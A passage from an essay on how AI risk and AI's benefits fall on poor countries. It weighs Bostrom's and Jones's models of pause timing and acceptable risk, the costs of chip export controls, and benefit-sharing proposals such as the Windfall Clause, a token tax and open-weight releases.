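| Chip export controls | Slower progress in the targeted countries | Fewer chips for running any model |

Governments could do much more of the work in the first row without slowing AI development. Jones found that, in most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

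If training were paused, poor countries would lose only what better models would have added. Clinics in Nairobi could keep the tool that checks their clinicians' notes, and about five in six working-age people in the Global South do not yet use existing models. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 took two new models away from users but did not limit the building of the next ones.

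### Bostrom's argument against waiting

In 2020 Nick Bostrom and his co-authors argued that a village girl in Azerbaijan deserves a share of AI's benefits because she shares its risks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when those benefits should arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, so waiting is dangerous too. The paper therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. It counts only the interests of people now alive.

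His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, and people would live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent (1 − 40/60).

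A second model lets developers wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if they launch today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ today's yearly risk of death (1/40) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. People should then wait about nine years if the risk today is 50 percent, eight months if it is 20 percent, and not at all if it is 5 percent. Very slow research also favours an early launch, since waiting would achieve little.

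Even when Bostrom allows for people who care less about the distant future, or who value each extra year less as their lives get longer, the best delay is usually still a few years or less. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. He advises developers to reach the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

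#### Do the poor have less time to wait?

Bostrom thinks poor people should want AI to launch earlier than rich people should, other things being equal. Poor people's lives are harder, so they have less to lose and more to gain, and he believes they can also expect to die sooner. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, therefore have a reason to favour an earlier launch.

Bostrom is probably wrong that the poor have fewer years left. People in poor countries die younger, but they are also much younger now. He reached his figure of 40 years by subtracting the world's median age from its life expectancy at birth. The same subtraction for each income group, using the *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020* from IIASA, an Austrian research institute, gives the following.

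| Income group | Life expectancy at birth | Median age | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80.9 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Upper-middle | 75.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| Lower-middle | 68.2 | 26.6 | 41.6 |
| Low | 63.5 | 19.0 | 44.5 |

With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 10.2 years for people in low-income countries and 9.3 for people in high-income ones. The method is crude, but a better one would probably widen this small gap. Life expectancy at birth includes the deaths of small children, which are far more common in poor countries, and a 19-year-old has already survived those years. Age therefore gives the poor no special reason to hurry, though Bostrom's point that they have less to lose because their lives are harder still stands.

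The cost of slower AI also depends on what people die of. Existing drugs and nets can prevent a child in Burkina Faso from dying of malaria, for a few thousand dollars per life saved. A child who dies of it there lacked a clinic with medicine in stock. Better AI might still have helped, for example by making a vaccine cheaper or making rich countries wealthy enough to give more. But new medicine often reaches the poor late. Effective treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and millions of Africans died of AIDS before it reached them.

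Bostrom's models give every living person the benefits on the day of launch. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but sets this aside. Unequal gains could completely change how much risk is worth taking for the poor. If the launch added only five years to the 40 a poor person had left, Bostrom's first formula would justify a risk of at most 11 percent (1 − 40/45). No risk would be justified if the launch added none.

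### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a similar question about income. How long should people keep using advanced AI if it raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, against the usual American rate of 2 percent, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction?

Jones's answer depends on what a year of life is worth. He puts it at about $250,000 for the average American, or six times the roughly $40,000 that person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In this case, people should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

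In one version of the model, the ratio is 6 + ln(c), where c is a person's consumption relative to the American average. For the ratio to reach ten, the average American's consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point falls to five, which Americans have already passed, so under this version they should never start.

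A person who consumes a tenth as much has a ratio of only 3.7. At the same 2 percent risk, she would want to use the AI for 13 years and would accept a 23 percent chance of extinction. The rich and the poor could therefore want opposite things from the same technology. Jones also notes that people with little would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards.

But this assumes that her income grows as fast as everyone else's. Suppose instead that people face a single gamble, with some chance of death now and a higher income for life if they survive. In this version of the model, 6 + ln(c) also measures the value of a person's life, with death valued at zero. The largest risk worth taking is then 1 minus the ratio of the value of her life now to its value after her income rises.

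| Rise in income if the gamble succeeds | Average American, $40,000 a year | Person on $4,000 a year | Person on $3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| By half | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the same proportional gain in income, poor people would accept a higher risk of death than rich people. But if AI made the American ten times richer and raised the income of the person on $4,000 by only half, the American would accept a 28 percent risk of death and the poorer person only 10 percent. The argument for developing AI quickly for the sake of the poor therefore depends on their getting a share of the gains.

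Some people might even lose income because of AI. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) gives an example in which AI raises total consumption by half but halves an ordinary household's share, leaving the household a quarter poorer. Such households might reasonably try to block AI that would make society richer overall, because they cannot buy stakes in the private companies that gain. Chen notes in his preface that this result holds only if there is no risk of extinction. He is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board and had AI agents write most of the paper. The worry applies even more to poor countries, where few people own shares of any kind.

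#### More cautious people

All these percentages come from a formula in which extra income adds to the value of life without limit. Jones prefers formulas in which even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount. Under those formulas, with a standard degree of caution, people should use the AI for four and a half years instead of 40 and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction instead of 33.

In a model by Jones, cautious people would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 5 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, but 29 percent if AI also halved the yearly death rate. Health gains and extinction losses are both measured in years of life, so the limit on how much extra money can improve a life does not affect the comparison. For poor people too, better medicine is a stronger reason than higher income to develop AI quickly.

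However, the formula for cautious people doesn't show what risks the very poor should accept, because it rates life below about a seventh of American consumption as worse than death. That is absurd, since billions of people live on less and want to go on living.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a much stronger conclusion about cautious people. They studied transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without such AI and, in their main case, by 30 percent with it. People who value income as in the first version of Jones's model would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction to get this AI. More cautious people would accept a chance of only about one in 100,000, so they would rather not develop it at any commonly cited level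 of risk. Even the less cautious group would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk.

The gap between 5 percent and one in 100,000 comes mostly from different assumptions about how close people already are to the highest possible value of life. For cautious people, Jones puts the average American at six-sevenths of that maximum, which leaves some room for improvement. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply that their representative person starts with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life is worth nothing. The value of her life is then already 99.998 percent of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing to it.

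Her consumption also looks like that of someone in a rich country. A person who consumed a tenth as much and was equally cautious would accept a risk of about one in 8,700, which is ten times what she would accept but still far below the superforecasters' one in 260. Under these assumptions, even people on modest incomes should refuse a risk that high.

Small technical details can also change the answer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to decisions about pausing AI. A year later, Houlden found a coding error and reported that pauses were worthwhile in some cases after all.

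#### Nobody asked them

These models all infer what people ought to accept from assumptions about what they value. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would find it crazy to be offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He also objects that the calculation ignores how much people care about future generations. He proposes that a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The poor could then stop a launch or allow it, because most people live in developing countries.

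Bostrom has answered part of this criticism. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this way of valuing the future, all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more complete view. His paper also says its results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

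### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose better AI would save 1 million lives a year in developing countries, which is more than malaria now kills. A year's delay would then mean 1 million more deaths. For the 6.79 billion people in those countries, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 million ÷ 6.79 billion, or about 0.015 percentage points. Excluding China, the threshold is nearly 0.019 percentage points.

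| Lives a year's delay would cost in developing countries | Cut in the chance of extinction needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0015 points |
| 1 million | 0.015 points |
| 10 million | 0.15 points |
| 50 million, or nearly everyone who dies there in a year | 0.74 points |

The last row is close to what Bostrom hopes for. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would have to achieve about 50 times as much as in the second row.

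Whether a pause can achieve so much depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, a one-year delay that led to 1 million deaths would have to remove about 1/26 of it to be worthwhile. At the AI specialists' estimate of 3 percent, the delay would have to remove about 1/200. At 0.01 percent, it would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. If the delay led to 50 million deaths, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.74 percentage points. That is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate, so they would have to oppose it.

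The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an 80 percent chance of a global catastrophe if the leading developer and its rival race each other, and a 6.7 percent chance if both respect a 24-month pause. If delay led to 1 million deaths a year, a two-year pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.03 percentage points to break even in expected lives. The cut in the model is thousands of times larger. Few experts think the risk is anywhere near 80 percent, though. If a pause removed the same proportion of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the cut would still be about 12 times what is needed to break even.

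The proportion is uncertain. If AI's period of fastest progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26 percent chance of catastrophe in the model. A pause by the leader alone works less well in either case. Its rival overtakes it after about 12 months, and the chance of catastrophe is still 29 percent with the shorter period and 49 percent with the longer one.

#### How a pause could go wrong

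A badly designed pause could lead to deaths without making anyone safer. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or governments might build a surveillance system to enforce it. He adds that a pause could cause a recession. That would hurt countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, which export parts for the AI boom, as well as the countries that build the models.

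The timing of a pause also affects how much poor countries lose. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most once they have the finished system, a short pause late in development would remove more risk per month than a long one now. It would also let poor countries have the medicines and forecasts that less powerful models make possible in the meantime. But developers would have to recognise when to pause, and a government that waited too long could not undo the delay.

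### Who bears the cost of chip controls

Poor countries can lose access to AI even when nobody pauses its development. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, all high-income, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, faced quotas. Within four months the department announced it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomacy.

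In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that controls based on computing power ration access by wealth and alliances, regardless of the danger a buyer poses. They call this "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. Countries that can't build their own systems have to rent them from companies in rich countries. Gupta and Reddie make a similar complaint about compute thresholds, which impose extra rules on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Large companies can afford the lawyers and secure buildings needed to meet those rules, but small laboratories often can't.

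The complaint is stronger against quotas than against thresholds. The best-known threshold, in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was set at 10²⁶ operations. A Ghanaian university adapting a small model to local languages would use a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not apply to it. The quotas would have affected poor countries unequally. They allowed most countries about 50,000 advanced chips over several years, far more than Malawi could pay for or power. India, with its plans for gigawatt data centres, might well have reached its limit.

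Quotas also do little to slow AI overall. When chips are scarce, the ones that India can't buy go to someone else, probably an American cloud company. The world's computing power stays about the same, and the leading companies own a larger share of it. Bostrom expects export restrictions to slow AI progress somewhat, which is plausible for China, the main target. Restricting sales to a country such as Brazil clearly harms that country, and the safety benefit is doubtful.

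Dependence is also risky, because a hospital in Kenya that rents its AI from abroad can suddenly lose access to it. Chips located in Kenya would help only if the hospital also had an open-weight model to run on them.

#### The danger of leaving AI uncontrolled

Defenders of controls can reply that the unrestricted spread of AI endangers the same people. Bostrom warns that even before anyone builds superintelligence, specialised systems could help more people make biological weapons or run large swarms of armed drones. A deadly pandemic would probably hit poor countries hardest, as past ones often have. A poor country might therefore be less safe if it and every other country could get unlimited chips, since the same chips that run crop forecasts can help to design a pathogen.

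Gupta and Reddie accept that AI can be a weapon but think governments are wrong to focus on restricting computing power. Ukraine's military uses targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest chatbot models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Chinese developers trained models as capable as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American limits. Governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America import surveillance tools far below any compute threshold, and their citizens have little protection against them.

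One proposal is to regulate AI by what it can do. Testers would regularly check whether a system can cause serious harm, for example by finding unknown software flaws or designing a new pathogen, and governments would base export limits on the results. This would make it easier for a Brazilian company to buy chips for weather forecasting, and would tighten restrictions on even a small model if it could help a terrorist.

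Controls on AI models' abilities are harder to enforce than controls on chips. A customs officer can count chips at a port, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and access to the model, and most poor countries have neither. Controls on abilities also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

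## Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

Governments and companies could also address the complaint of injustice by changing who gains from AI without interfering in its development. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI makes. The idea appeals to people with different aims. The UN's advisory body wants sharing to help poor countries develop, while officials in the Trump administration have promoted American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets.

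Most of the discussion concerns five proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Whoever the fund's managers choose | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Contract law |
| Token tax | Developers or their users | The government where the user lives | Each sale | Tax authorities, using cloud companies' records |
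| UN fund | Governments, companies and foundations | Developing countries | Nothing, since gifts are voluntary | Nothing |
| Subsidised compute | Mostly the taxpayers of the country that runs it | Local researchers and start-ups | A successful application | The government's own budget |
| Open-weight releases | The developer, in lost sales | Anyone with the hardware | The developer's decision | Nothing, but nobody can undo a release |

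### A pledge on extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits, before such profits become likely. The obligation would work like an income tax with brackets set as shares of world output. For example, if world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would have earned about 1.7% of world output, and that share would determine which brackets apply.

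| Part of the profit | Bracket (share of world output) | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $160 billion |
| Total | | | $170.8 billion |

Above 10 percent of world output, the rate would be 50 percent. If the company's whole payment went to the 6.79 billion people in developing countries, each would get about $25 a year, or eight days' income for someone living on $3 a day. If it went only to the poorest 800 million, each would get a little over $210, or more than two months' income. The total would not be far below the roughly $200 billion a year that rich governments have recently given in aid.

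Smaller profits would raise almost nothing. Five companies earning $400 billion each would together make the same $2 trillion, but each would owe only $2.8 billion, for a total of $2 per person. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion is below the first threshold, so it would owe nothing now even if it had no costs. A clause that only developers signed would also miss the chipmakers and cloud companies that collect much of the money.

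In 2019, signing the clause looked cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and put the expected cost of its pledge at about $650 million in present value, though their stated assumptions give a figure closer to $1 billion. Their legal argument relies on this low cost. American courts usually let directors give company money away if the company might plausibly benefit, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options were reasonable pay then, although they later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

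The argument gets weaker as enormous profits become more likely. Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1.3 trillion each, presumably because they think such profits are possible. Directors who signed today would be giving away something valuable, and shareholders would have more reason to sue.

From 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about a quarter of the company and announced it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers. This could become the largest transfer any AI company has made, but the foundation has no obligation to spend the money in poor countries. The change also shows that a company can renegotiate a promise about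 future profits before it has to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and strategic accounting too, and think careful drafting would solve only part of the problem.

### A tax where the user lives

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the windfall might be better overall. A researcher at Oxford's Environmental Change Institute has suggested using a windfall tax on AI profits for environmental and development goals. But the revenue would go mainly to the American treasury, and Congress would have to agree to send it abroad.

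The token tax that *Position* proposes avoids this problem. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge business customers by the token. The government of the country where the user lives would add a percentage to the bill. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. If the count could not be verified from outside, a standard rate for that type of model would apply. As a last resort, auditors would examine the developer's system directly. Only direct examination would work for now, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two methods.

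A flat tax per token could charge an Amharic speaker more than an English speaker for the same question, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Position* therefore recommends separate standard rates for different languages.

A tax on AI companies' local sales would raise little in countries where few people pay for AI. Suppose a million people in a country of 50 million each pay $20 a month for a chatbot. A 10 percent tax would raise $24 million a year, or 48 cents per person. If the company raised its price to cover the tax, local users would pay it instead of shareholders in California. The government could still spend the money on people who don't use AI, but the country as a whole would be no richer. Some users on tight budgets would also give up the service.

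A company could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The bigger obstacle is that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax the sales of American digital companies. In June 2025 Canada cancelled such a tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya has far less to bargain with than Canada. *Position* suggests that countries act in regional groups and cites the European Union's data protection law as a precedent, but the EU could insist on that law because companies couldn't afford to leave its market.

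### Funds and shared computing power

Carme Artigas and James Manyika, who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, argued in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* for a global AI fund to support data sharing, digital infrastructure and local AI businesses. Secretary-General António Guterres then submitted a report to the General Assembly on "voluntary financing options", which World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists among the UN's steps on AI. He has since set a $3 billion target for the fund, which is 44 cents for each person in developing countries and about what Anthropic spends on compute in a month. The fund does not appear to have received any money.

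Other programmes have got further, though most are small.

| Programme | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, launched at the Paris summit in 2025 | $400 million pledged, $2.5 billion sought | France, foundations and companies |
| Emirati AI initiative for Africa, 2025 | $1 billion pledged | United Arab Emirates |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | More than $100 million pledged | American government and AI companies |
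| IndiaAI Mission, 2024 | About $1.25 billion budgeted over five years | Indian taxpayers |

Excluding India's own spending, the pledges total about $1.5 billion, or 22 cents per person in developing countries. Private investors put almost 200 times as much into American AI in 2025 alone. Sponsors publicise pledges more than payments, so it is hard to establish how much of the $1.5 billion has reached recipients.

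India's programme is the clearest example of subsidised compute. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), the government pays for access to a pool of about 18,000 graphics chips, decides who may use them, and subsidises start-ups, researchers and universities. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing shares its machines with researchers across southern Africa. Both programmes help local people build and study AI but do little to move income from rich countries to poor ones. Indian taxpayers pay for India's chips, and much of the price goes to Nvidia. The pool is a tiny fraction of what a single frontier developer such as xAI owns.

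Chips may not be the best thing to subsidise. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel concluded in November 2026 that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel found that data can be reused more than any other investment but attracts the least money. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it also recommended writing test questions with native speakers, because a model that works well in English may fail in other languages. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had similarly argued that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone".

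The panel added that countries taking this route can avoid many of AI's risks. That is true of biased answers and dependence on a foreign supplier, but a country that uses only small local models would still be exposed to a pandemic that someone started with the help of a large one.

Open-weight releases cost poor countries' governments nothing, and Nigeria already has N-ATLAS, an open-source model for its own languages. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the think-tank network that advises the G7, warns that a few providers can withdraw access to AI at any time. It recommends binding access rights and contracts that guarantee continued service, but people who use a downloaded open-weight model don't need either.

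### Sharing under conditions of safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It proposes combining three approaches: redistributing income, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading (non-proliferation). It also sets out what developing countries need to have in place before they can benefit.

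*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents several proposals from a workshop. India could open its national supercomputers to partner countries, hand out credits for computing time, host multilingual models and train other governments' staff. Owners of important AI patents could license them together through a patent pool, as drug companies have done with HIV medicines. Developers could release models under open licences that include safeguards. A group led by developing countries could review the uses and harms of AI already in service, so that evidence about countries such as Kenya or Indonesia would influence what funders pay for.

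Developers can share a crop-forecasting model without sharing dangerous capabilities, because it can't help anyone make a weapon. General-purpose models are harder to share safely, because the model that helps a nurse interpret a test may also help a terrorist with laboratory work. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse the terrorist, but it can also cut off the nurse. Releasing the weights secures the nurse's access but lets the terrorist remove the safeguards.

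A government or developer could sort models by the worst harm they make possible. It could release the weights of the least dangerous, offer the stronger ones through a monitored service, and limit the most dangerous to people repairing defences, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But few governments can test models, so most would have little say over which ones their citizens may use. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that the rivalry between the United States and China already affects how AI's benefits spread.

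Non-proliferation also restrains the recipients of a technology more than its creators. Keeping a pathogen-design model from a militia makes everyone safer, but it wouldn't stop a California company from losing control of its own system.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The best-known precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gained recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

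The restraint has held up well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason for the restraint, since bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection.

Poor countries got less from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, most of them rich or very large, and Africa's only working one is in South Africa. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund has roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries. Some of its work has been valuable, such as helping Zanzibar in the 1990s to rid its main island of tsetse flies, which spread a deadly cattle disease, by releasing sterile males. But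 the fund is small compared with what the treaty's wording suggested. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow, but none has disarmed. India, which had refused to sign the treaty and had tested bombs, gained access to civilian nuclear trade in 2008 anyway.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how a similar arrangement could work for AI. Users in member countries could reach a frontier model through a central service, or a licensed company in each country could hold a copy. Inspectors would monitor the licensed companies for copying and dangerous modifications, much as nuclear inspectors check that power stations don't divert fuel. Copying would be harder to detect than diversion, because a stolen copy leaves the original in place.

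The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require governments to work "in good-faith" towards "effective measures" for sharing the benefits of safe AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses almost the same words for disarmament, which has not been achieved, so poor countries would do well to insist on specific amounts and dates.

Developing countries would also have less to trade for a share of AI's benefits than Sweden had when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sweden had worked on a bomb, so it gave up a real option to build one. Most developing countries couldn't build frontier AI, so their promise not to build it is worth little. They could instead offer to screen DNA orders, report smuggled chips and refuse to host data centres that evade safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States use money or monitored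 access to its best models to bring other countries into a coalition on safe AI development. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful governments could use the same offer to force poorer ones into policies against their interests.

### Which complaints sharing answers

The next table compares how far each proposal would address the complaints of the farmer in Niger about consent, her share of the gains and her say in decisions.

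| Proposal | Consent | A share | A say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | No | Yes, if one company earns enough | No |
| Token tax | No | A little, through her government | Over how her government spends the tax |
| UN fund | No | A little | Over the fund, if poor countries help to run it |
| Subsidised compute | No | Mostly skills and services | Indirectly, if it trains people who can test models |
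| Open-weight releases | No | Yes, if someone near her can run the model | Over how people use the model, but not over its release |
| Access in return for safety cooperation | Partly, since her government can decline | Yes | Only if the deal also limits developers |

None of the first five obtains her consent, and accepting a payment after companies have created the danger would not mean she had agreed to it.

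In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot use four tests of justice, one of which is who bears the costs. By that test, the five proposals do little for Congolese miners or Kenyan data workers, since none directs money to the people AI has already harmed.

Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing is unnecessary because AI will spread through ordinary markets. That may be true of cheap chatbots, but markets are not spreading the income. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* therefore goes beyond the Windfall Clause and considers changes made before the profits arrive. One such change would be to spread ownership of AI companies. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy their shares and distribute the dividends internationally. Shares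 can carry votes, so this might give poor countries a little influence as well as income. It would also give their governments a financial reason to oppose any rule that reduced AI companies' profits, including safety rules.

### Whether sharing and safety compete

None of the five proposals would do much to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and open-weight releases may raise it. Even generous sharing is unlikely to make up for a large risk. About 5 million children under five die each year, nearly all of them in developing countries. If payments from AI companies prevented every one of those deaths, it would take almost 14 years to save as many lives as those countries would lose, on average, from a one-percentage-point chance of extinction. The Windfall Clause pays only if the company succeeds and people survive to collect the money, so it can't compensate anyone for extinction.

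Reducing AI's risks would not by itself share its benefits. Even if it fully protected a farmer in a poor country from an AI catastrophe, the profits from AI would still go to companies in California.

Sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks compete less for money than for diplomatic attention. A windfall would arrive years from now, after most of the safety work has to be done, and it would come from companies that don't give to malaria charities today. But a government with one official for AI can't push for both cheap chips and independent inspections, and so far most such governments have pushed for access.

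In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety and security make lasting innovation possible, so poor countries don't have to choose between safety and innovation. This is convincing for everyday reliability, since a clinic will soon stop using a model that gives dangerous advice in its patients' language, but less convincing for extinction risk, because a country can enjoy years of profitable AI while that risk grows.

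A trade between rich and poor countries is the most promising way to link sharing AI's benefits with controlling its risks. Rich governments want other countries to help control dangerous AI, and poor governments want access to the technology. Dennis and colleagues think governments and donors can start now with low-risk help, such as internet connections and AI tools for health or farming, while they negotiate over the rest. If those negotiations also gave poor countries' experts a part in testing frontier models, poor countries would get a share of the gains and some say over the risks, and more people would be looking for faults before a release.
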